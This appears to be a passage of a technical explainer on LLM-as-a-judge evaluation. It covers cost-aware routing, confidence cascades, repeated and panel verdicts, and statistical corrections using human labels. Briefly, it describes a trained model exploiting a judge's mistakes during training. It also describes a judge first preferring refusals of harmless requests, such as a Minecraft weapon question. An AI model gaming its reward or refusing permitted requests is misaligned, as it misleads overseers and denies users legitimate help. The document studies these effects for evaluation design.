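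2. **Set the budget.** A small neural network receives a numerical representation of the question and both responses, and returns the probability that the judge should reason. Training looks for the network with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a budget C. A budget of 4 allows four times the tokens of direct judging.
3. **Prepare for changed data.** The algorithm gives more weight to training cases on which the current router does badly. The weight for reward is proportional to exp((r̄ − r)/τ), where r is the reward on the case, r̄ is the average reward, and a smaller τ makes the reweighting stronger. The weight for cost is proportional to exp((c − c̄)/τ), so expensive cases count for more.
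4. **Alternate between the router and a price.** The algorithm adjusts the router to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ is a price on tokens. It then raises λ if the average cost is over budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under. It repeats the two adjustments many times.

The budget can be applied case by case by setting λ, the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies one extra unit of spending. Suppose λ is 0.02, a direct verdict costs one unit and reasoning costs six. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

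The reweighting approximates the worst mix of training cases within a fixed distance of the actual mix. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one, so if a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, they receive about two-fifths of the weight. This prepares the router for data with more of the kinds of hard cases it was trained on, but it cannot add kinds of cases that were missing from training.

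Zhang and colleagues compared RACER with three earlier routers on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, none of which they had used in training. The budget was 4. The table gives average accuracy, with actual cost in brackets.

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.2% (3.6) | 71.6% (3.4) | 69.4% (3.8) | 71.3% (2.6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% (3.4) | 84.3% (2.7) | 84.7% (3.4) | 84.1% (2.5) |
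| Qwen3 8B | 90.0% (3.9) | 88.9% (3.4) | 88.2% (4.1) | 86.8% (2.6) |

RACER beat the best of the other routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With the 1.7B and 8B judges, it used more tokens than that router, so part of its advantage may come from using more of the budget. With the 4B judge, token use was equal and RACER was 1.1 points better.

With the Llama 3.1 8B judges, the router RACER, given a budget of 2.5, reached 80.4% accuracy using 2.45 times the tokens of direct judging. Reasoning on every case reached 79.9% using 4.1 times the tokens. Reasoning as often as RACER did, but on randomly chosen cases, reached only 75.0% using 2.88 times the tokens. A router can beat constant reasoning because reasoning turns some right verdicts into wrong ones.

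These costs include only the judge's tokens, not the cost of running the embedding model that the researchers used to represent each case for the router. That model has 4 billion parameters, as many as the middle judge.

Asking the judge whether it needs to reason is not a substitute for training. All three Qwen3 models, when asked, chose reasoning on more than 99% of cases, so this saved almost nothing compared with reasoning every time.

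The method has less evidence behind it on changed data than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues turned off cost reweighting in the main benchmark tests. They tested it separately by training on safety data, where reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict, and testing on data where it used 4.7 times as many. The version with cost reweighting stayed within its budget but was less accurate than the versions without it. When judging cost less on the test data than on the training data, reweighting for reward gave the highest accuracy. A designer therefore has to guess whether costs will rise or fall before choosing the settings.

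### One judge that reflects only when unsure

The cheap judge and the fallback can be the same model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained Qwen3-14B to compare two responses by first writing a single token, A or B. Software reads the probabilities of both tokens and computes

confidence = |log p(A) − log p(B)|.

At the default threshold of 5, the first verdict stands if the model assigns one answer a probability of at least 99.3%, about 148 times that of the other. Otherwise the model writes a reflection and a second verdict. Because the model gives the first verdict without reasoning, its confidence avoids the false certainty that a written argument produces.

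A model that reconsiders its own verdict may just defend it. To discourage this, the researchers used every training pair twice, once with A as the first verdict and once with B, and rewarded only a correct final verdict. A model that always repeated the first verdict would therefore be right half the time.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
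| Reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |
| Share of cases below the threshold | 32.7% | 41.3% | 66.1% | |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in quality despite differences in style. The 82.9% in the paper's abstract is the result when the judge reflects every time. Reflecting only when unsure added 4.3 points, compared with 6.1 for reflecting every time.

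Selective reflection would have gained less over a better cheap judge. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same base model to give only a verdict, and it averaged 79.2%. Selective reflection scores 1.9 points higher than that judge, but it generates an average of 298 output tokens per case on RewardBench and 1,114 on JudgeBench, compared with a handful for the verdict-only judge.

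The best threshold depends on the data. Raising it from 5 to 7 improved accuracy on RM-Bench by 2.3 points but used 55% more output tokens. On RewardBench, the same change improved accuracy by only 0.1 points and used 88% more tokens. On JudgeBench, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and used 31% more tokens.

Errors made with high confidence limit how much any threshold can help. Of the verdicts above the threshold, 3.0% were wrong on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench. The researchers then forced the model to reflect on these errors too. It corrected only 10 of 61 on RewardBench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench, so most of them would have remained in a cascade with any threshold. On RM-Bench it corrected 385 of 877, so the model often gave high confidence to wrong verdicts that reflection would have corrected.

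Two of the cases concern requests that sound dangerous. In one, a user asked how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. The model first chose a refusal, but its confidence was only 0.13, which triggered reflection. It then identified the request as being about the game and chose the crafting instructions. In the other case, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. The model again chose a refusal, and its confidence of 5.62 was high enough for the verdict to stand without reflection. When the researchers made it reflect anyway, its reasoning supported the refusal.

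### Cascades that start with a decision model

A decision model looks like an ideal first judge because it costs very little and returns a confidence or probability with each answer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by replaying verdicts they had already collected. For each threshold, they kept the decision model's confident verdicts and replaced the rest with an LLM judge's.

They chose thresholds in two ways. The first, which they call an oracle threshold, is the one that scores best on the same cases used to measure it. Its success is partly luck, because the best of about twenty thresholds partly reflects chance features of the sample. They chose the second, a held-out threshold, on a random half of the outputs and measured its accuracy on the other half, over 50 random splits. The held-out accuracy is closer to what a team gets when it sets a threshold on labelled outputs and applies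 it to new ones.

The table shows the cascades with Jev first. The "best single judge" is the most accurate option among the three LLM judges and Jev's own question types. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the cascade matched the best LLM judge on one half of the data, then compared the cascade with that judge on the other half.

| What the judge graded | Gain over best single judge, ideal | Gain, held-out | Cost ÷ best LLM judge's | Accuracy against best LLM judge |
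|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | −0.4 | −1.0 | 7% | +1.2 |
| Chatbot replies on health | +2.0 | +1.5 | 16% | −0.5 |
| Learners' essays | 0.0 | −0.1 | 100% | −0.1 |
| Single dialogue turns | −5.2 | −7.3 | 46% | −0.7 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.0 | −0.9 | 78% | −2.1 |
| Assistant replies | +0.6 | −0.9 | 36% | −1.8 |
| Long answers to Reddit questions | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39% | −0.7 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | +0.3 | −0.7 | 48% | −1.1 |
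| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31% | −0.2 |

On seven of the nine panels, the cascade cost less than half as much as the best LLM judge, usually with a loss of about a point or less. With the Decider first, the same was true on six panels. When the LLM judges graded whole rubrics in joint calls, it was true on four panels with either decision model. These estimates assume that each verdict passed to the fallback costs the fallback's average per verdict. With joint calls the real cost would be higher, because the judge has to read the whole output again even if only one criterion is in doubt.

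The gains in accuracy are much less impressive. The largest in the table, on the health replies, comes from 270 kept verdicts. Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 18 of them, and the reverse was true on 10, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Across all runs with low-priced fallbacks, including those with joint calls and high reasoning effort, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds. With a more expensive model from each company as the fallback, the most any cascade gained was 1.7 points over the best single judge in either price range.

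Shared errors explain both the savings and the lack of improvement. If the fallback would have repeated Jev's mistake, skipping it saves money without changing accuracy. Of the 147 Jev verdicts that were kept on the Topical-Chat replies, Jev alone was right on two and Gemini alone on one.

On the essays, Jev's confidence did not predict its errors, and Gemini was far more accurate. At the ideal threshold, the cascade sent 99.9% of the verdicts to Gemini, so it cost slightly more than Gemini alone.

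Jev with Score questions was the best judge on the single dialogue turns, at 70.7%. It beat all the cascades, which used Choice questions, and its answers cost about 1/650 as much as Gemini's verdicts. Improving the cheap judge's questions is worth trying before adding a fallback.

A fallback can also make verdicts worse. On the essays, when the Decider used its Choice questions, Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the verdicts the Decider got wrong and 52.8% of those the Decider got right. Sending a typical verdict to Gemini was therefore more likely to make it wrong than to correct it.

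### A guarantee of human agreement

Most cascades aim to match the fallback judge, which may itself agree poorly with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, designed one that aims for a chosen level of agreement with human raters. Each comparison goes first to Mistral 7B, then to GPT-3.5 and finally to GPT-4, moving on only when the current model's confidence is too low to meet that target. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

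One way to measure a judge's confidence is to prompt it five times, each time with five different examples of human choices, and average the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. Averaging lowers the confidence estimate when the verdict depends on which examples the judge saw. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and agreement with humans from 22 percentage points to under 10.

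They set the thresholds on about 500 comparisons with human labels. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step, each time calculating how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, given the number of labelled cases above the threshold. They stop before this upper bound exceeds the permitted rate. Suppose a team permits 15% disagreement and a single judge disagrees with people on 10% of the cases above a threshold. The threshold passes if there are 200 such cases, because the upper bound is about 13%, but fails if there are only 50, because the bound rises to about 18%.

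The researchers set a target of 85% agreement and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Splits that reached 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 where its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just reaches 85% on the labelled sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
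| Cascade with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row shows why the bound matters. A threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled sample misses it on new cases almost half the time. The cascade was designed to meet the target on at least 90% of splits, and it did so while using GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the verdicts.

The guarantee covers only the comparisons that the cascade judges. The cascade abstained on more than a third of all comparisons, and a team must pay people to judge those or leave them out. Leaving them out makes the remaining sample easier, because human raters also agreed less on the abstained cases. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on those cases, against 90.2% on the others. The guarantee also applies only to average agreement, so agreement could be well below 85% on one type of question.

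With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much, still met the target on 90.3% of splits, and judged 60.9% of comparisons. For a target of 80%, the cost fell to 0.22 times the GPT-4 baseline and coverage rose to 77.6%. The judges are now obsolete, so these prices and coverage rates are mainly of historical interest, but the method for setting thresholds works with any judge that reports a confidence.

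### Labels and changed data

Human labels can cost more than a cascade saves. In the earlier example of a ten-criterion rubric, grading 1,000 outputs costs $0.15 with Jev and $1.21 with GPT-6 Luna in joint calls. A cascade that sends 30% of the outputs from Jev to Luna costs $0.51, which saves $0.70 compared with using Luna for all of them. If labelling 500 outputs costs $500, the team has to grade more than 700,000 outputs to recover that expense. With GPT-6 Astra as the fallback, at $121 per 1,000 outputs, the team recovers it after about 6,000.

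Even a large labelled sample measures the effect on accuracy only roughly, because the effect depends on the few cases that only one judge gets right. In the example with 14 and 20 exclusive successes among 1,000 cases, the estimated loss is 0.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 0.5. On six panels in the replayed cascades, a threshold that matched the best LLM judge on one half of the outputs matched it on the other half only 46% to 64% of the time.

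The exact threshold often matters little. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.75 did as well as the ideal one on five of the seven panels with ordered scales. The exceptions were the essays and the whole dialogues, where Jev had to send nearly every case on to match Gemini.

A threshold can stop working when the data changes. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds on the assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The cascade still reached 85% agreement on 91.0% of splits, though it judged only 55.4% of comparisons. The questions and human preferences all came from the same site, so the test does not cover what happens when a product gains a new kind of user or a new task.

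Changing the judge can also invalidate a threshold. After Zhu and colleagues trained their model, its confidence scores were lower overall, so the old threshold would have sent more cases to reflection. A team can monitor such changes by also sending the fallback a small random sample of cases above the confidence threshold. A rise in disagreement between the two judges suggests that the threshold needs resetting. Some of the sample still needs human labels, because this check cannot detect errors that both judges make.

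## Dividing a fixed budget between items, repeats and better verdicts

A team with a fixed budget for judging can grade more outputs, collect several verdicts per output, pay for a better judge, or buy human labels to measure the judge's errors. Repeated verdicts help most when the judge is ranking outputs of similar quality. When the goal is to estimate a pass rate, grading more outputs usually helps more, until uncertainty about the judge's error rates becomes the larger problem. After that, human labels or a better judge help more.

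### Random and systematic error

If the same judge grades the same answer many times, its verdicts may vary. This variation is random error, and averaging the verdicts reduces it. Systematic error is the gap between the judge's long-run average and the right verdict, and repeating the request does not change it.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers as pass or fail. It is always right on 80 of them, always wrong on 10, and right 60% of the time on the other 10. With one verdict per answer, it gets 86 right on average. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises this to 86.5 and the majority of nine to 87.3, but no number of votes can raise it above 90. If the judge were right only 40% of the time on the other 10, extra votes would lower its accuracy from 84 towards 80.

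*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern when LLM judges ranked responses. The variance of the rankings fell steadily as the judges used more computation, but some bias remained. Likely sources include the judges' preference for their own writing and their sensitivity to the order of the responses.

Errors that recur each time the judge scores the same output can still cancel in an average across outputs if the judge wrongly passes about as many as it wrongly fails, but general leniency does not cancel. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that disagreement between judges adds an error that remains however many items the benchmark contains.

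### Repeating one judge

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) measured how much repeated verdicts help. Each of the 1,753 test cases has one right response and three worse ones. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Each judge wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each response separately, and Lail averaged up to eight scores per response.

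| Judge | One score | Mean of two | Mean of three | Mean of five | Mean of eight | Cost of eight, relative to one from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores from the mini model beat one from the full model by 7.5 points for 1.2 times the cost. Eight from the nano model roughly matched the full model's single score for 0.4 times the cost. For the full model, the second and third scores accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain from repeated scoring.

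Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. Lail counted a tie as a wrong answer, and ties fell from 353 with one score to 77 with eight. With one score, ties account for about 72% of the full model's errors. If every tie had been between the right response and one other, and had earned half a point, going from one score to eight would have raised accuracy only from about 82% to 84%. The actual gain under half credit is probably somewhat larger, since some ties would have involved more responses or left out the right one. Breaking ties is still useful to a team that needs a ranking, but where the provider returns token probabilities, the mean score weighted by those probabilities can break many ties in a single call.

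Lail requested all eight scores in one call, so they cost only five times as much as one. OpenAI's interface has a setting, *n*, for the number of completions, and OpenAI charges for the prompt only once per call. Eight separate requests without caching would have cost 60% more. Lail's costs imply that the judge read about 576 tokens per response and wrote about 125. The setting saves a smaller share of the cost when a judge reasons at length, because the team still pays for all the output.

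The benefit of averaging also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A single score was about equally accurate at every temperature, but averaging eight scores added 9.8 points at a temperature of 1.0 and 4.6 at 0. This second gain is surprising because many developers expect identical replies at 0. Lail attributes the gain at 0 to small numerical differences between runs on graphics processors.

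Lail tested two changes to the prompt, and the results show which kind of error each one reduces. The first change added a sentence about what to look for, such as valid steps and a correct final answer in mathematics. This raised the full model's accuracy by 3.0 points with one score and by 2.1 points with eight, so most of the benefit remained after averaging. The added sentence cost almost nothing. With it, eight scores from the mini model reached 81.5% accuracy, the same as eight from the full model without it. However, the sentences were matched to the benchmark's categories, so a team needs to know what kind of task each output answers.

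The second change was to show the judge another response with its score as a reference point. This raised accuracy by one or two points when the judge gave a single score, and by almost nothing when eight scores were averaged. The example probably reduced the same random variation that averaging removes. Adding the example to the prompt that already had the extra sentence lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6%.

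Extra repeats bring a small judge's verdicts closer to a large judge's but do not make them match. The mini model chose the same winner as the full model in 65.1% of cases with one score, 77.5% with five and 78.7% with eight. The slow rise after five suggests that most of the remaining disagreement is systematic.

### How much another vote can add

For a pass-or-fail criterion, a team can calculate the most that extra votes could add before buying them. If it takes the majority of three verdicts on each output, a two-to-one split leaves one verdict in the minority, so the majority can correct a single verdict in at most a third of the split cases. As a share of all outputs, that is half the rate at which two verdicts on the same output disagree.

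Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this calculation in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They used GPT-5.5 without reasoning to judge responses on single criteria and collected three independent verdicts on each. Any two verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time on average, with little difference between the three datasets. Taking the majority of three could therefore raise accuracy by at most 2.6 points, if the majority were right every time the verdicts were not unanimous. If it were right in two-thirds of those cases, the gain would be about 0.9 points. In a larger sample, single verdicts differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time.

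Extra votes can help more on difficult criteria. On criteria that the model under test met in 10% to 90% of its attempts, two verdicts agreed 88.9% of the time, which limits the gain from extra votes to 5.6 points. A team can estimate its own limit by sending a sample of requests twice and checking how often the verdicts agree.

A team that repeats judgments need not spread the repeats evenly. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses each new request to score the output with the highest ratio of score variance to verdicts already collected. If one output's scores have a variance of 4 and another's have a variance of 1, ten requests are divided eight to two. In the paper's tests, the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the requests.

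The method assumes that the judge's average score is the true score, so it reduces random error in the scores but doesn't correct the judge's bias. It also depends on variance, which is only a weak sign of error. In Lail's experiment, the correlation between a response's score variance and the correctness of the judgment was −0.13.

### Panels of different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel could reduce errors that one judge would repeat. How much it helps depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. A panel of *k* judges is worth about

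k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. With ρ = 0, ten judges count as ten. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between its nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent votes. Even if all ten agree, they provide only about as much evidence as three or four independent judges. Choosing models from different families, varying the style of prompt or changing the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

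As the panel grows, the number of independent votes it is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.206, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent votes, and at 0.391 to fewer than three. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few judges.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In the comparison of twelve judges by Mikhailov and colleagues, a majority vote of the top five reached a macro-F1 of 48.9, above their individual average of 46.4 but below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached alone. Adding weaker judges lowered the vote's score to 46.5 with nine judges and 45.7 with all twelve. A panel is a reasonable hedge for a team that has no labels to identify the best judge, but a team with labels will usually do better to find that judge and pay for one call instead of five.

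When the aim is an average score, a team can use several judges without having each one grade every output. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates the judges across the outputs so that each grades an equal share. Differences in leniency between the judges then cancel in the average, and the total cost is about the same as using a single judge. The rotation cannot correct leniency that all the judges share.

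### More outputs or more verdicts on each

Most evaluations aim to estimate an average, such as the share of a model's answers that pass. Its uncertainty has two parts, since outputs differ from one another and verdicts on the same output vary. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for repeated runs of coding tests that applies equally to repeated verdicts. With N outputs and R verdicts on each, the variance of the average is

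(B + W/R) ÷ N,

where B is the variance between outputs and W is the average variance between verdicts on the same output. Repeats reduce only W, while more outputs reduce both.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of outputs and two of its verdicts on the same output agree 95% of the time. Then W is 0.025 and B is 0.215. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the long-run value, depends on how the team spends its money:

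| Outputs | Verdicts on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.55 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.47 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.49 points |

Nine thousand extra verdicts on the same outputs barely reduce the uncertainty, while the same number on new outputs cuts it by more than two-thirds. The advantage of new outputs disappears if the team has no more to grade. If the team cares only about a fixed set of test questions and grades all of them, B no longer adds uncertainty, and only the variation between verdicts remains.

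### Correcting a judge's pass rate

More outputs give a precise estimate of how often the judge says "pass", which may differ from how often the outputs deserve to. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can correct the difference. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

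p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

- *p* is the true pass rate.
- *q* is the share of outputs that the judge passes.
- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails.

The formula follows from counting the two ways an output can pass. The judge passes p × Se of all outputs correctly and (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) by mistake. Setting q equal to their sum and solving for p gives the correction.

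If 60% of outputs are good and the judge is right on 80% of both good and bad ones, it passes 56% of them (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The correction recovers the true pass rate, (0.56 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 60%. Uncorrected scores also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model has a true pass rate of 65%, the judge passes 59% of its outputs, so a five-point improvement appears as three points.

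### A cheap judge on 10,000 outputs or a better one on 1,000

Suppose the true pass rate is 60% and the same budget buys either 10,000 verdicts from a judge that is right 80% of the time or 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time. Both judges are equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If the team knows the error rates exactly, the standard error of the corrected pass rate is

√[q(1 − q)/n] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1),

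where *n* is the number of outputs judged. This is 0.008 for the cheap judge and 0.020 for the better one. The cheap judge wins easily, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

In practice, a team has to estimate the error rates from human labels. With *m₁* labelled good outputs and *m₀* labelled bad ones, the standard error becomes

√[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

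| Human labels | Cheap judge, 10,000 outputs | Better judge, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 200 good and 200 bad | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 good and 1,000 bad | 0.017 | 0.021 |

With 200 labels of each kind, the more accurate judge is the better choice. Grading more outputs would hardly help the cheap judge, because its standard error would still be 0.034 with unlimited outputs. Nearly all its uncertainty comes from the estimated error rates, and dividing by 0.6 instead of 0.8 magnifies that uncertainty. The cheap judge becomes the better choice again at about 500 labels of each kind.

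The example also assumes that the outputs are free. Suppose each output costs 5 cents to produce, and a verdict costs 0.1 cents from the cheap judge and 1 cent from the better one. Producing and judging 10,000 outputs with the cheap judge then costs $510, enough for 8,500 outputs with the better judge. The better judge would give the more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.007, even if the error rates were known. When the system under test is expensive to run, as with an agent that works for hours, saving money on the judge makes little sense.

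### When human labels alone are better

In the example with 400 labels, the team would have done better to ignore both judges. If people label 400 randomly chosen outputs from the model under test, the share they pass has a standard error of 0.024, lower than that of either corrected estimate. With about 1,600 outputs instead of 1,000, the better judge's corrected estimate would be as precise as the one from human labels alone.

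Lee and colleagues work out when a judge gives a better estimate of the pass rate than its calibration labels alone, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

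A team that does use the correction can get more from its labels by choosing how many good and bad outputs to include. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good of about

(1/q − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)].

Suppose the judge passes 80% of outputs, wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The ratio is 0.25 × 2, or one bad output for every two good ones. The judge is less accurate on bad outputs, but errors in measuring its accuracy there matter less because there are few of them. The researchers suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to get the starting values.

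### Comparing two systems

The correction is attractive mainly because a team can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on each model's outputs.

Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the second makes more persuasive mistakes. The judge passes 80% of good outputs from either model. It fails 80% of the first model's bad outputs but only 70% of the second's, so it passes 56% of the first model's outputs and 60% of the second's. If the team corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the first model's outputs, the estimates become 60% and 67%, which widens the false gap from four points to almost seven.

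*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger distortions when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
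| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, and the true difference fell well outside the interval. The sum Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by 0.09 made the estimate useless.

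Fiedler recommends reporting this sum for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. A small difference does not guarantee that sharing a correction is safe. In mathematics, the data were consistent with no difference between the models, yet the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead when the two were almost tied.

PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels instead of the judge's error rates. People label a sample of the model's outputs, and the estimate is

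human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. If they follow them poorly, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method was the most reliable in Fiedler's tests, though in biology it still overstated Gemma's lead by about ten points.

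PPI++ needs new labels for each model, and the labelled sample has to resemble the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that the basic form of the method becomes biased if the sample has a different true pass rate, for instance because it comes from an earlier version of the product. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the pass rate differs, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The safest choice for an important comparison is to have people label a random sample of current outputs from both models.

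### Splitting the budget between judge and humans

A team that can collect new labels has to decide how many outputs to send to people. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best share for a design in which a cheap rater grades every output and a costly one also grades a random sample. The team then uses the average difference between the two raters' grades on the sample to correct the cheap rater's overall average. Unlike a cascade, this design also checks outputs on which the cheap rater is confident, so the cheap rater's confident errors do not bias the corrected average.

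The best share to send to the costly rater is

√[(c₁/c₂) × E/(V − E)],

where *c₁* and *c₂* are the prices of a cheap and a costly verdict. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *E* is the share of outputs on which the two raters disagree, and *V* is p(1 − p), with p the costly rater's pass rate. In the next table, people pass 60% of outputs and a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's verdict. The last column gives the budget needed to match the precision of human labels alone.

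| Judge disagrees with humans on | Share to send to humans | Budget, relative to humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 8% | 52% |
| 20% | 22% | 91% |
| 24% or more | 100% | 100% |

A judge that is wrong on a fifth of outputs saves only 9%, even if each verdict costs a hundredth as much as a human's. Making its verdicts cheaper would save at most about eight more percentage points, while halving its errors would cut the bill by more than two-fifths. If human work makes up most of the cost, paying more for a more accurate judge can lower the total.

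The expensive rater can also focus on outputs the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. The best probability of sending an output to the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Weighting each checked output by the inverse of that probability keeps the average unbiased.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. For a typical error of five percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that the costly rater alone required. However, the costly rater was a majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the estimate would have inherited any consistent errors Gemini made. Another test used human labels as the costly rater to judge whether a source supported an answer. There, choosing the outputs by uncertainty did little better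 than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater's uncertainty varied little and predicted its errors poorly. A team without a well-tested measure of uncertainty can therefore start with a random sample.

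## Where fast judges are used and what their errors do

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. A live safety filter can use a fast first judge because a second judge checks whatever the first one flags. Fast judges are most dangerous in training, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the main experiment on this problem, using a slower judge did not solve it.

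| Use | Who waits | Verdicts needed | Effect of one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live safety check | The user | At least one per message | Blocks a harmless request or allows a harmful one |
| Reward in training | The training run | Tens of thousands per step | Rewards a bad answer or punishes a good one |
| Published benchmark | Nobody in particular | Thousands per ranking | Barely moves the average |
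| Safety audit | A reviewer choosing what to read | Dozens per transcript | Wastes the reviewer's time or hides a bad transcript |
| Regression test | A developer | Often hundreds per change | Adds a little noise to the comparison |

### Live checks on users' messages

A safety check that must finish before the model answers delays every reply. In *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for small models, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 2.15 milliseconds to write a token for one user on an NVIDIA B300 processor, and 6.35 milliseconds when sixteen users with long conversations shared the processor. At these speeds, a one-token verdict takes a few milliseconds, not counting the time to read the message, and 300 tokens of reasoning take between 0.6 and 1.9 seconds.

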